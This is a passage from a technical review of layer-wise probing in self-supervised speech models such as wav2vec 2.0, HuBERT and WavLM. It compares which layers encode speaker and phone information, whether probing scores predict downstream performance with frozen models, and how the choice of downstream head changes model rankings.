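Mohamed and colleagues found that models differ far more on speakers than on phones. In the late layers of wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec, speaker accuracy even falls below that of randomly initialised networks, partly because accuracy in these untrained networks rises with depth. Mohamed and colleagues suspect that later layers take in more context, which in effect averages the features over the whole utterance.

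A rough calculation shows how this could work. In an untrained transformer the attention scores are close to arbitrary and differ little, so each position takes in something near the average of the whole recording. Suppose again that a frame's vector is $h_t = s + c_t$, where $s$ is the constant voice and $c_t$ the changing sound. One untrained layer then outputs approximately

$$h'_t \approx (s + c_t) + A(s + \bar c)$$

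where $A$ is a random matrix and $\bar c$ is the average of the sounds, which is similar for most long recordings. The voice now contributes twice and the changing sound only once. Further layers repeat the effect, so a probe on single frames finds the speaker more and more easily, although the network has learned nothing. A probe on whole utterances already does the averaging itself and would gain little from this.

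If a trained layer scores below this baseline, training has made the speaker harder to read than averaging alone would. But pre-training may not be the cause. Mohamed and colleagues label their wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec models "base-960h", the name that the model-sharing site Hugging Face uses for versions with additional training on transcription, which favors discarding information about the voice. If they used these versions, the low scores may come from the additional training.

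The single-frame probes of Shen and colleagues make this plausible. In wav2vec 2.0 Base, speaker accuracy rises towards the late layers when the model is only pre-trained, but falls when it is fine-tuned for speech recognition. The rise could be partly due to averaging over context, but it still contradicts a simple rule that speakers are easiest to read in early layers.

Some late layers of wav2vec 2.0 behave irregularly even without fine-tuning. Gubian and colleagues used only pre-trained models, and speaker accuracy in layers 11 and 12 of the French model is again below the untrained baseline. Layer 11 of the English model is also irregular.

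Sadok and Alameda-Pineda measured something that may be related. From one recording's vectors they calculated how the variation is distributed over directions, with $\tilde\lambda_r$ as the share of direction $r$, and took the entropy

$$E = -\sum_r \tilde\lambda_r \log \tilde\lambda_r$$

Entropy, scaled here to a maximum of 1, is low when a few directions account for almost all the variation. In most models it declines gradually from about 0.82 to 0.75, but in wav2vec 2.0 Base it drops sharply at layer 11, nearly to the level of a plain spectrogram. The remaining directions could still contain speaker information, but a briefly trained probe might miss it because the differences there are so small.

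### Larger models and Whisper

The 24-layer and 48-layer models in the study by Chiu and colleagues identify speakers much better than the 12-layer ones. WavLM Large reaches 98.7% in layer 3, about the same as the specialised speaker recognition networks in their comparison (98.0–98.4%). HuBERT Large peaks at 95.2% in layer 3, and the 48-layer HuBERT XLarge at 95.6% in layer 6. These are still early layers, but in several of the large models speaker accuracy dips at intermediate depths and then recovers. Wav2vec 2.0 Large has its highest score, 96.0%, in layer 19. Its probes for gender and loudness also do best there, so layer 19 seems rich in acoustic detail generally.

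*INSPIRE* (2026), a benchmark for finding recordings that match an instruction, reports no such late peak in large models. Its speaker search works best with the lower to middle layers of HuBERT Large and WavLM Large and gets worse in deeper layers. Chiu and colleagues find the peak in the same place, but they also report a recovery.

The results conflict more sharply for wav2vec 2.0 Large. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Transformer Layers in Wav2Vec 2.0, XLS-R, and Whisper*, Stuhlmann and Saxer (2025) calculated how closely each layer's vectors correlate with the identities of 50 speakers. The correlation is highest in layers 1 to 5 and lowest in layers 22 to 24. The version of the model they used may again explain the conflict, because they list speech recognition as its training objective. They also used a different measure and far fewer speakers.

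Stuhlmann and Saxer find the highest speaker correlation in Whisper at layer 13 of 24. Zhou and colleagues also find the best layer of their small Whisper halfway up, at the third of six. Stuhlmann and Saxer suggest that Whisper differs from wav2vec 2.0 here because it starts from a spectrogram instead of the waveform.

Gender may become readable even later. In *Beyond Transcription* (2025), a study of how speech recognisers work internally, a linear probe on Whisper's encoder identifies the speaker's gender with 55.5% accuracy at layer 0 and 94.6% at layer 25. But in the Kazakh version, gender is almost perfectly readable at every layer.

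| Model | Best speaker layer | Best phone layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base (12 layers) | 3 in Chiu and colleagues, 1 in Zhou and colleagues | 7–8 in Tanibata and colleagues |
| HuBERT Base (12 layers) | 0 in Chiu and colleagues, 5 in Zhou and colleagues | 9 in Tanibata and colleagues, 7–8 in Sadok and Alameda-Pineda |
| WavLM Base (12 layers) | 0 in Chiu and colleagues, 1 in Zhou and colleagues | 7–8 in Sadok and Alameda-Pineda |
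| data2vec Base (12 layers) | Early layers in Sadok and Alameda-Pineda | 4 in Sadok and Alameda-Pineda |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large (24 layers) | 19 in Chiu and colleagues, 1–5 in Stuhlmann and Saxer | No phone probe |
| WavLM Large (24 layers) | 3 in Chiu and colleagues | No phone probe |
| Whisper small, Kazakh (12 layers) | 2–5 in Aldabergen and colleagues | No phone probe |

In HuBERT Base and WavLM Base, speakers can generally be read best in early layers and phones in late layers. This pattern is less certain for wav2vec 2.0 Base, where the best layer for speakers depends on whether the probe is given single frames or averages. The pattern fails for phones in data2vec, and for speakers in wav2vec 2.0 Large if the result from Chiu and colleagues holds. These studies include no phone probes for Whisper, and its speaker results differ between versions.

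### How the training targets shape the layers

HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 have almost the same architecture, so the difference between their late layers must come mainly from training. Two possible causes are wav2vec 2.0's contrastive objective, which HuBERT doesn't share, and HuBERT's second round of training.

Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, separated the two. They built a version of HuBERT with wav2vec 2.0's contrastive objective and trained both versions for two rounds. To examine the layers they used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for the weighted combinations of a layer's dimensions and of the labels that correlate most strongly:

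$$\rho = \max_{u,\,v}\; \mathrm{corr}(u^\top h,\; v^\top y)$$

Here $h$ is a vector from the layer, and $y$ encodes the phone or speaker. The method then finds further pairs of combinations that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The CCA similarity is a weighted average of the correlations within all the pairs.

The second round of training changed the late layers much more than the choice of objective did. After one round, the correlation with phones dropped steeply beyond layer 9, and the correlation with speakers was highest in the final layers. After two rounds, phones remained readable through the last layer, while the correlation with speakers faded. A third round of HuBERT weakened the speaker correlation further. More training alone doesn't explain this, because a wav2vec 2.0 model trained for as many updates as both rounds combined still resembled the first-round models.

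Huo and Dunbar propose that the last layers convert the network's more abstract middle representation into the form needed to predict the training targets. In HuBERT's first round, the targets are clusters of acoustic features, so the last layers return to acoustic detail. In the second round, the targets are clusters of vectors from layer 6, which already reflect phones more than raw sound, so predicting them doesn't require the last layers to discard phone information. The targets for wav2vec 2.0 come from its own convolutional output, which is also close to the acoustics. This could also explain why speaker information returns in the late layers of wav2vec 2.0 Large, though nobody has tested this on that model.

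The training checkpoints from Tanibata and colleagues also support this. HuBERT's best layer for phones is layer 5 after 250,000 updates on the acoustic targets, and layer 9 after a fresh network is trained for 250,000 updates on the second set of targets. Layer 5's margin is less than 0.002, so averages over groups of layers are better evidence. Between the end of the first round and the end of the second, the average phone score in layers 10 to 12 rises from 0.61 to 0.74, while the average in layers 1 to 3 barely changes.

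de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, saw the same contrast in six models that they trained on 831 hours of Dutch. They measured how well phones form separate clusters, using recordings of a single speaker so that differences between voices could not distort the result. Second-round HuBERT keeps this structure into its final layers, whereas first-round HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 lose much of it.

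Even small changes to the targets can affect phone accuracy. In *Cluster Assignments in Soft Targets Shape Speech Representations*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied S-JEPA, a model that predicts a probability for each of 100 clusters instead of a single label. They kept the most likely cluster's probability and shuffled the rest among the other clusters. Phone accuracy was lower with the shuffled targets in all three training runs, by 1.55, 0.12 and 1.07 percentage points. Only the targets differed, so they must have caused the drop. However, the scores are averages over layers 4 to 6, so they don't show whether the best layer changed.

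Huo and Dunbar offer two reasons why these objectives favour phones over speakers. The acoustic features used to form the first clusters already suppress much of the voice. Each training example also contains only one speaker, so the network never compares two voices directly. WavLM's training, however, mixes in second voices, which Chiu and colleagues see as a reason for its strong speaker scores.

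If the training objective determines the order in which speaker and phone information appear across the layers, training on speakers should change that order. *What Do Self-Supervised Speech and Speaker Models Learn?* (Ashihara, Delcroix and colleagues, 2024) tested two copies of a compact speaker recognition network, one trained with speaker labels and one without. It fed a weighted sum of all the layers to a head and examined the learned weights, a less direct measure than probing each layer separately. For WavLM Large, the head draws speaker information mainly from the lower half of the layers and phone information from later ones. For both speaker networks, phone recognition relies most on the first block, but its error rate is still about 34%, compared with 4.3% for WavLM Large. The first block is therefore only the best of a set of layers that all represent phones poorly.

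## Does the layer that probes best also work best when the model is frozen?

Probing results are useful in practice only if a downstream head does better on the layers that probe well. Researchers test this by freezing the speech model, training a head on one layer at a time and comparing the head's results with the probing results. The two sets of results agree well enough for phone and speech recognition to rule out poor layers. There is less evidence for speaker recognition, and in voice conversion, a layer whose speaker information is easy to extract can make the result worse.

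### How projection-weighted CCA scores a layer

Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022), in *Comparative Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, scored layers with projection-weighted CCA instead of a trained probe. It is a version of the CCA similarity that Huo and Dunbar used, and a matrix formula gives the solution directly, without gradient training. For phones, it works as follows:

1. Take about 7,000 phone segments. Each has a vector $h$ from the layer and a label vector $y$ with 39 entries, one per phone. The entry for the correct phone is 1 and the rest are 0.
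2. Find the pairs of directions as in ordinary CCA, which for phones gives at most 39 pairs. Their correlations are $\rho_1$, $\rho_2$ and so on, starting with the strongest.
3. Average the correlations, giving more weight to the projections that account for more of the original data:

$$\mathrm{PWCCA} = \sum_{i} w_i\, \rho_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\sum_j |\langle x_j, z_i\rangle|}{\sum_k \sum_j |\langle x_j, z_k\rangle|}$$

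Here $z_i$ is the list of values of the $i$-th projection over all segments, and $x_j$ is the same list for the $j$-th original dimension. The weighting reduces the influence of correlations that come from a minor quirk of the data. For example, correlations of 0.9 and 0.3 with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a similarity of 0.78, whereas a plain average would give 0.60.

The first correlation, $\rho_1$, would be a poor measure on its own. In the doctoral thesis *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, which extends this work, Pasad (2025) found that $\rho_1$ is high in every layer because labels of this kind always include some contrast that is easy to detect. The layers differ only when the measure also includes the harder contrasts.

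Pasad and colleagues fitted the directions on 80% of the segments and measured the correlations on held-out ones, so a layer could not score well by overfitting.

### Phone and speech recognition

The downstream comparison used heads trained on single layers of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT for phone recognition, speech recognition and three tasks that involve understanding a spoken command. It included all 12 layers of the smaller models and, to save computation, every other layer of the 24-layer models.

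They also calculated CCA similarity with word labels, using 500 different words. Across ten combinations of model and task, the mean rank correlation between this score and task performance was 0.90. The correlation was lower, at 0.66, for the layer weights that a head learns when it receives a weighted sum of all layers, even though those weights are trained on the task itself.

For phone and speech recognition, the best layer was always among the top six by CCA similarity, with either phone or word labels. This is a loose criterion, since a randomly chosen layer in a 12-layer model would meet it half the time. For the three understanding tasks, the best layer was among the top three by word-level similarity. CCA similarity can narrow the search, but finding the best layer still requires training heads on several layers.

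Searching for the best single layer can be worth the effort. In speech recognition, that layer beat the weighted sum by 4–9% (relative) for three of the models. It was never one of the last two layers, so a user could discard those and save some computation.

CCA similarity was a very poor guide to performance in one case. Layers 22 and 24 of wav2vec 2.0 Large had a decent phone score of 0.6, but the speech recognition heads failed to converge. One possible reason is that correlations don't depend on the scale of the vectors. Multiplying every vector in a layer by 0.001 leaves its CCA similarity unchanged, but a head trained by gradient descent may then learn far too slowly. In their 2024 evaluation, Yang and colleagues found unusually small values in this model's last layer, which could explain the failure at layer 24.

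Two limits matter more for whether probing predicts downstream performance in general. The CCA samples and the recognition tasks both came from LibriSpeech, so their good agreement doesn't show that CCA results from audiobooks would hold for other recordings. Pasad and colleagues also didn't test any speaker tasks.

### Other tools for choosing a layer

In the thesis, Pasad compared projection-weighted CCA with several other ways of scoring layers. The comparison covered the Base and Large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and data2vec, and four downstream tasks: phone recognition, speech recognition and two understanding tasks.

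| Tool | What it measures | Value as a guide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projection-weighted CCA | Correlation between projections of vectors and labels | The most reliable overall, also across models |
| Linear classifier | Accuracy in predicting the label | Good within most models, weaker across models |
| Mutual information | How much a vector's cluster reveals about its label | Weaker correlation with task results |
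| Centered kernel alignment | Similarity of the distances between points in the two spaces | Low scores that hardly separate good layers |
| Procrustes distance | Remaining distance after the best rotation | Scores near zero in every layer for word meaning |

The linear classifier in this table is an ordinary probe. Within one model, its accuracy usually correlates with task performance. But when Pasad pooled the layers of all six models, many had almost the same high probe accuracy and different task results. When probe accuracy is already close to its maximum, it can't show which of two good layers is better. The probe is also slower than CCA, taking about 11 seconds for a single run for phones on one layer on an ordinary processor, compared with 1.4 seconds.

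The tools' results differ most for data2vec. In the Base version, three of them show phone information peaking at layer 4, where Sadok and Alameda-Pineda also found the peak with linear probes. CCA similarity instead has two peaks, and the linear classifier stays accurate into the later layers. Data2vec is also the main reason phone-level CCA similarity predicts phone recognition less well than word-level similarity. Pasad suspects that data2vec spreads information about a phone beyond that phone's own frames.

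Shifting phone information by a few frames would hurt a phone probe more than a phone recogniser. The probe has to identify each phone from the vectors at its position. The recogniser in these tests is trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a method that requires the right phones in the right order but not at exact times, so it can still use the shifted information. The single-layer results of Yang and colleagues fit this explanation. In data2vec Large, one of the final layers alone gave a phone error rate of 2.58%, almost the same as the 2.55% for the weighted sum.

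### Speaker identification on single layers

For wav2vec 2.0 Base, using only the last layer instead of the weighted sum makes both phone recognition and speaker identification much worse (section 1). For HuBERT Base, Yang and colleagues found that the same change raised the phone error rate much less, from 5.41% to 6.85%, but still greatly reduced speaker identification accuracy, from 81.42% to 64.84%.

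One would have predicted this difference from the layer maps. In the probes by Tanibata and colleagues, phone scores fall steeply towards the end of wav2vec 2.0 but hardly at all in HuBERT. Most studies find that speakers become harder to identify from the late layers of both models.

The weighted sum doesn't always help. For TERA, an older model, it slightly lowered performance on both tasks. *PRiSM* (2026), a benchmark of phone information in speech models, found that it helped on some tasks and hurt on others, and that no model improved on all of them.

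Yang and colleagues also trained heads on every second layer of several models. Phone recognition worked best with the higher layers, speaker identification with the middle ones, and noise removal with the lower ones. For speaker identification with wav2vec 2.0 Base and HuBERT Base, the best single layer beat the weighted sum. *Towards Automatic Assessment of Self-Supervised Speech Models using Rank* (2024) compared layers 0, 3, 6 and 9 and found that layer 3 was best for speakers and layer 6 for phones.

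In both studies, as in the probes, the best layer for recognizing speakers comes before the best layer for phones. But the best speaker layer is in the middle of the model in these studies, while most of the speaker probes described earlier peak in the first few layers. The demands of the task can't explain this gap, because the SUPERB head for speaker identification is itself a linear classifier on averaged vectors. Differences in the recordings, the number of speakers and the training of the classifier are more likely causes. Speaker verification would be a better test of whether the layer-by-layer probing results carry over to downstream tasks, but neither study ran it on single layers.

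The 2024 study on rank also tested a measure that needs no labels, the effective rank of the vectors, which is roughly the number of directions over which they spread. Among differently trained models compared at the same layer, those with a higher rank tended to do better. Within one model, though, layers 6 and 9 had a higher rank than layer 3 but identified speakers less accurately, so effective rank can be misleading for choosing a layer.

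### Why a large layer weight does not mark a useful layer

One training run produces a learned weight for every layer, so reading the weights seems an easy way to find the best layer. *Large-scale Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning for Automatic Speaker Verification* (2021) used this method and concluded that the lower layers hold more useful speaker information, so users might be able to discard the upper ones. Ashihara and colleagues also relied on such weights.

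One problem is numerical scale. The head receives $\alpha_l h_l$ from layer $l$, so the contribution of a layer depends on the size of its vectors as well as on its weight. Suppose that two layers are equally useful, but typical values are 10 in the first and 0.1 in the second. For equal contributions, the weights have to satisfy

$$10\,\alpha_1 = 0.1\,\alpha_2, \qquad \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = 1,$$

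which gives $\alpha_1 \approx 0.01$ and $\alpha_2 \approx 0.99$. Someone who read these weights as importance would think that the second layer did nearly all the work.

Yang and colleagues found that the last layer in the Large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM has very small values and receives an extremely large weight. In wav2vec 2.0, this layer performs poorly when used alone.

To remove the effect, they normalised the vectors of every layer to the same scale and retrained the heads. The rank correlation between layer weight and single-layer performance was still only 0.393 for phone recognition and 0.494 for speaker identification. In both wav2vec 2.0 Large and HuBERT Large, the layer with the highest weight for speaker identification was not the layer that performed best on its own.

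Scale is therefore only part of the explanation. Another likely cause is that neighbouring layers resemble each other. If $h_5$ and $h_6$ were identical, the head would receive the same input whether all the weight was on layer 5, all on layer 6 or half on each. Training could settle on any of these, so a useful layer may end up with a small weight because its neighbour already supplies the same information. This would also fit the weights that Yang and colleagues found, which vary jaggedly from layer to layer even though single-layer performance changes smoothly with depth. The weights also change considerably with the choice of head, as Zaiem and colleagues showed.

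### When speaker information does harm

Voice conversion turns a recording into the same words in another person's voice. In SUPERB's version, a synthesiser learns to turn features from a frozen speech model into a spectrogram, using 60 utterances by the target speaker. During training, the features and the spectrogram come from the same person, so any trace of the voice in the features can only help. In use, the features come from a different speaker, whose voice can then carry over into the output.

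Yang and colleagues measured quality mainly by mel-cepstral distortion, the spectral distance between the converted speech and a reference recording (lower is better).

| Model | Speaker identification, weighted sum | Distortion, weighted sum | Distortion, best single layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| data2vec Large | 79.24% | 7.02 | 6.75 |
| HuBERT Large | 90.33% | 7.22 | 7.06 |
| WavLM Large | 95.25% | 7.30 | 7.06 |
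| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 86.15% | 7.63 | 7.5 |

Among the top three models, those that identify speakers less accurately convert voices better. In data2vec Large, speaker accuracy falls to 7.38% in the final layers, where phone information is best. The wav2vec 2.0 model doesn't fit this pattern because it also makes more phone errors, and none of its layers combines good phone information with as little speaker information as those final layers of data2vec Large.

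Using a single layer improved voice conversion for every model. Layers with higher learned weights tended to give worse conversion (rank correlation −0.693). The synthesiser is trained only on the target speaker's speech, so training does not penalise it for relying on the layers that carry the most voice detail.

Models differ in many ways besides speaker information, so a comparison between them can't isolate its effect. Ruggiero, Testa and colleagues (2025), in *Eta-WavLM*, changed the speaker information within one layer, the 15th of WavLM Large. They took a summary $d$ of the voice from a separate speaker recognition network and fitted a linear equation for each frame's vector $s_t$:

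$$s_t = A^\top d + b + \eta_t$$

They then kept only the remainder $\eta_t$, the part the voice summary doesn't predict. With ten speakers, a classifier's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 55.7%. Voice conversion improved on every measure. For one target speaker, the word error rate dropped from 4.56% to 3.81%, similarity to the target rose from 89.5% to 92.5%, and listeners' ratings rose from 3.84 to 4.00 out of 5. Results also improved for a second, noisier target speaker.

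Ruggiero and colleagues also tried nine variants of the method that removed different amounts of speaker information. Across these variants, the rank correlation between speaker accuracy and similarity to the target was −0.83. This is much better evidence than the comparison between models, though the voice summary may also contain some information about recording conditions.

For voice conversion, a speaker probe can still be informative, but a low score is better. *Investigating self-supervised features for expressive, multilingual voice conversion* (2025) describes a system whose first version averages layers 8 to 12 of WavLM Base+, or 7 to 12 of HuBERT Base, to avoid the early layers where earlier studies had found speaker information.

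### Articulation as a predictor of phone recognition

The CCA scores and the phone recogniser both depend on how well a layer separates phones. In *Predicting within and across language phoneme recognition performance*, Ji, Patel and Scharenborg (2022) probed for something more basic, how the speaker produces each sound. They trained linear classifiers on single frames to predict seven articulatory features, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate, where the mouth narrows and whether the lips are round. They then trained a phone recogniser on the same frozen representations. The study compares models rather than layers within one model.

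| Features | English: probe F1 | English: PER | Mboshi: probe F1 | Mboshi: PER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MFCC | 0.637 | 24.9% | 0.656 | 56.3% |
| CPC | 0.719 | 22.3% | 0.692 | 45.9% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.769 | 13.4% | 0.762 | 32.6% |
| HuBERT | 0.856 | 10.2% | 0.831 | 23.0% |

MFCCs are standard acoustic features computed without pre-training, and CPC is the contrastive predictive coding model from section 1. Mboshi is a Bantu language absent from every model's pre-training data. The order is the same in all four columns, and the Pearson correlation between probe score and phone error rate has a magnitude of 0.949 for English and 0.990 for Mboshi.

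These correlations come from only four points: three models and one baseline. If the data are normally distributed and there is no real relationship, a correlation from four points is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, so the two-sided p-value is $1 - |r|$. That gives 0.051 for English, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and 0.010 for Mboshi. Much of the correlation also comes from the two extremes, the weak MFCC baseline and HuBERT. The Mboshi result is more interesting because the ranking is the same in a language unrelated to English, but the corpus contains only three speakers.

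### How much a correlation across layers can show

Comparisons across layers have more points but a different problem. Spearman's rank correlation, which Pasad and colleagues used, depends on the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each layer:

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

With $n = 12$ layers, $r_s$ has to reach about 0.59 to be significant at the 5% level, and with six layers about 0.89.

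Both figures assume independent points, which layers are not. Each transformer layer adds a change to the output of the layer below, so neighbouring layers usually have similar scores. Two smooth curves that both rise and then fall can correlate strongly by coincidence. A common approximation for the effective number of points is

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1 - a_1 a_2}{1 + a_1 a_2},$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the correlations between neighbouring values in each curve. If both are 0.6, 12 layers provide about as much information as 5.6 independent points, and the threshold is closer to 0.89 than to 0.59.

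By that standard, a correlation of 0.90 would be barely significant for one model and one task. Pasad and colleagues' result is more convincing because 0.90 is an average over ten combinations of model and task, although several share a model and therefore a CCA curve. Very small p-values from a single network deserve more suspicion. *How to Estimate Model Transferability of Pre-Trained Speech Models?* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.87 across the layers of one model, with a p-value of $6 \times 10^{-6}$, which only makes sense if each layer counts as separate evidence.

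Even a real, high correlation doesn't guarantee the right choice of layer. Suppose a probe ranks 12 layers perfectly, except that the layer it ranks first is only fourth best at the task. That layer is off by three places and the three better layers are off by one each, so the squared differences add up to 12 and $r_s$ is still 0.96. The flatter the task curve is near its peak, the less this error matters.

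Research on detecting artificial voices suggests that performance often varies little between layers of similar depth. *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (Beheshti, Rostami and Chen, 2026) used probes to choose four layers of a frozen 24-layer model before training a detector. Replacing a chosen layer with another from the same range of depths changed the error no more than retraining did, but choosing one outside that range raised it by up to five times. The detector had a 28% lower error rate than an earlier system that used all the layers. However, the researchers scored the probes on the same test sets as the finished detector, so the choice of layers benefited from the test data. Linear probes were close to chance on unfamiliar recordings, so the researchers used decision trees instead.

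In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, Elabid and Arar (2026) tested how stable a layer ranking is. They trained a small classifier on each layer of a frozen WavLM Base to tell real from artificial speech, first with the original recordings and then without the silence at the beginning and end. Real recordings have longer silences in the standard test set, so a classifier can use the length of the silence to tell the two apart.

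Without this clue, the error rate for layer 1 rose from 3.15% to 15.97%. About a fifth of all pairs of layers switched order, but layer 5 remained the best on this test set. On recordings collected from public sources, layer 4 was best in both conditions. When Elabid and Arar resampled the speakers, the best layer stayed best in 55% to 99% of the resamples, depending on the test set and the method. They also cite two other studies of the same frozen model. One found that layer 4 was best, and the other, which used a newer dataset, found that layer 11 was.

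## Do comparisons between models survive a change of classifier?

Someone building a speaker recognition system has to choose a model as well as a layer. Benchmarks such as SUPERB rank models using one fixed head per task. If a different head would change the order, the ranking applies only to the head the benchmark used.

In 2023, Zaiem and colleagues tested nine frozen models on seven tasks, using two different heads for each task. Changing the head barely affected the models' ranking for speech recognition on LibriSpeech, but it noticeably changed the ranking for every other task. For one of those tasks, the two rankings were almost unrelated.

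### Nine models and two sets of heads

The nine models were the Base and Large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and data2vec, plus DistilHuBERT, a compressed copy of HuBERT Base with a quarter of its parameters. The smaller WavLM was Base+, which is the same size as Base but was trained on far more audio. The first set of heads followed SUPERB's designs, and the second came from the research literature on each task. Every head took a learned weighted sum of the model's layers as input.

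| Task | First head | Second head | Mean score, first and second head | Pearson | Spearman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech recognition, LibriSpeech | BiLSTM | Conformer | 5.8% and 6.5% word errors | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Speech recognition, spontaneous English | BiLSTM | ContextNet | 34.2% and 32.4% word errors | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Speech recognition, Welsh | BiLSTM | Two dense layers | 50.6% and 74.5% word errors | 0.59 | 0.62 |
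| Speech recognition, Basque | BiLSTM | Two dense layers | 44.7% and 69.5% word errors | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Speaker verification | x-vector | ECAPA-TDNN | 5.2% and 2.78% EER | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Emotion recognition | Average and linear | ECAPA-TDNN | 67.7% and 73.0% accuracy | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Intent classification | Average and linear | BiLSTM and linear | 62.1% and 79.0% accuracy | 0.75 | 0.66 |

A BiLSTM is a recurrent network that reads the frames in both directions. Conformer and ContextNet are newer speech recognition networks. The correlations compare the nine scores from the first head with the nine from the second. Pearson's correlation, unlike Spearman's, reflects the size of the differences between scores. None of the tasks is phone recognition, so speech recognition is the closest substitute.

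On LibriSpeech, only two pairs of adjacent models swap ranks, and a third head gives almost the same order (Spearman 0.98). Zaiem and colleagues suspect that the models are specialised for this corpus, which is regularly part of their pre-training data. The scores also fall into separate groups. With the BiLSTM, word error rates are 3.1–3.7% for the Large models, 5.3–6.2% for the Base models and 14.0% for DistilHuBERT, so a new head would have to change a score a lot to move a model from one group to another.

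For Basque, five of the nine models are within 0.8 points of each other with the BiLSTM, so their order means little. The biggest change is in wav2vec 2.0 Large, which has the lowest error rate with the BiLSTM (38.0%) and the highest with the dense layers (78.5%). Without this model, the Spearman correlation would be 0.64 instead of 0.15. The dense layers are the weaker classifier in this task. They have 1.9 million parameters for a Base model, compared with 40.3 million for the BiLSTM, and they label each frame without using the neighbouring frames.

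Nine models are also very few for estimating a correlation. An approximate 95% interval for a rank correlation $r_s$ from $n$ models is

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r_s) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

This gives 0.86 to 0.99 for LibriSpeech, −0.57 to 0.74 for Basque and 0.17 to 0.94 for speaker verification. The difference between LibriSpeech and Basque is therefore real, but the speaker ranking could be almost as stable as the LibriSpeech ranking or as unstable as the Basque one.

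### Which models move in the speaker ranking

Both speaker heads turn a recording into one compact vector. The x-vector network passes the frames through layers that each combine a few neighbouring frames, then takes the mean and standard deviation over the whole recording and compresses them. ECAPA-TDNN follows the same outline, but it also rescales features according to the whole recording, combines the outputs of several of its layers, and learns how much each frame should count in the average, so silence can count for less. With input from a Base model, ECAPA-TDNN has 9.2 million parameters and the x-vector network has 7.0 million.

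| Input | EER with x-vector | EER with ECAPA-TDNN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WavLM Large | 2.98% | 1.77% |
| WavLM Base+ | 3.74% | 1.76% |
| HuBERT Base | 4.50% | 2.40% |
| data2vec Large | 4.89% | 2.67% |
| HuBERT Large | 5.20% | 3.84% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 5.29% | 2.82% |
| data2vec Base | 5.43% | 3.75% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 5.69% | 3.17% |
| DistilHuBERT | 9.10% | 2.85% |
| Spectrogram, no pre-training | 9.28% | 3.41% |

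Two models account for most of the change in order. HuBERT Large drops from fifth to last of the nine, and DistilHuBERT rises from last to sixth. Their squared rank differences are 16 and 9, out of a total of 30:

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6 \times 30}{9 \times 80} = 0.75$$

The Pearson correlation is only 0.47 because DistilHuBERT's score with the x-vector head is far from the others. Without DistilHuBERT, it would be 0.85. The top four models are the same with both heads, so the ranking is more stable than the Pearson correlation suggests.

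HuBERT Base beats HuBERT Large with both heads, and its lead grows from 0.70 to 1.44 points. DistilHuBERT with ECAPA-TDNN (2.85%) slightly beats WavLM Large with the x-vector head (2.98%), although WavLM Large has 13 times as many parameters. A better head can therefore make up for a much smaller model, but WavLM Large is far ahead when both use ECAPA-TDNN. *Speech Self-Supervised Representation Benchmarking* (Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues, 2023), the shorter conference version of the study, reports that the DistilHuBERT system uses 249 billion multiply-accumulate operations per batch of eight recordings, compared with 881 billion for the WavLM system.

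With ECAPA-TDNN as the head, a plain spectrogram beats two pre-trained models, HuBERT Large and data2vec Base. The average pre-trained model has a 44% lower error rate than the spectrogram when both use the x-vector head, but only an 18% lower one when both use ECAPA-TDNN. ECAPA-TDNN is the stronger head and learns much of the task itself, so pre-training contributes less to its scores.

### HuBERT Base and Large in three studies

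Two later studies also tested several speaker heads on frozen models, using the same corpus, VoxCeleb1. *Can you Remove the Downstream Model for Speaker Recognition* (Aldeneh, Higuchi and colleagues, 2024) compared six models, and *CA-MHFA* (Peng, Mošner and colleagues, 2024) compared nine. All three studies ranked HuBERT Base above HuBERT Large with the x-vector head. With ECAPA-TDNN, the two later studies ranked these models in the opposite order from the first study.

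| Study | x-vector: Base | x-vector: Large | ECAPA-TDNN: Base | ECAPA-TDNN: Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zaiem and colleagues | 4.50% | 5.20% | 2.40% | 3.84% |
| Aldeneh and colleagues | 4.41% | 5.28% | 3.81% | 3.14% |
| Peng and colleagues | 5.65% | 6.02% | 3.29% | 2.71% |

The result of the comparison therefore depends on how the experimenters train the head as well as on which head they use. HuBERT Large's last place may be due more to one training setup than to the model.

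In the results from Peng and colleagues, every Base model beats the Large model of the same family with the x-vector head but loses to it with ECAPA-TDNN. The Spearman correlation between the model rankings under the two classifiers, calculated from the published scores, is 0.48.

Peng and colleagues also tested two lighter, simpler heads. Each learns two weighted sums of the layers, one to compute a weight for each frame and one to supply the frame's content, and then takes the weighted average of the frames. The second head also uses neighbouring frames to compute each frame's weight. Both heads put the nine models in the same order, which has a correlation of 0.95 with the ECAPA-TDNN ranking. The three stronger heads thus rank the models similarly, and the x-vector head is the exception. This matters because SUPERB uses the x-vector head for its speaker verification ranking.

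### The head also changes which layers matter

Changing the head can change which layers are chosen as well as which model. In Zaiem and colleagues' emotion recognition experiments, the linear head put weight only on layers above the ninth in the Base models, and almost all of it on the last layer for HuBERT and WavLM. The ECAPA-TDNN head spread the weight over many layers, though for data2vec it put most of it on the first two. For speaker verification, both heads put the most weight on early layers, as most speaker probes would suggest.

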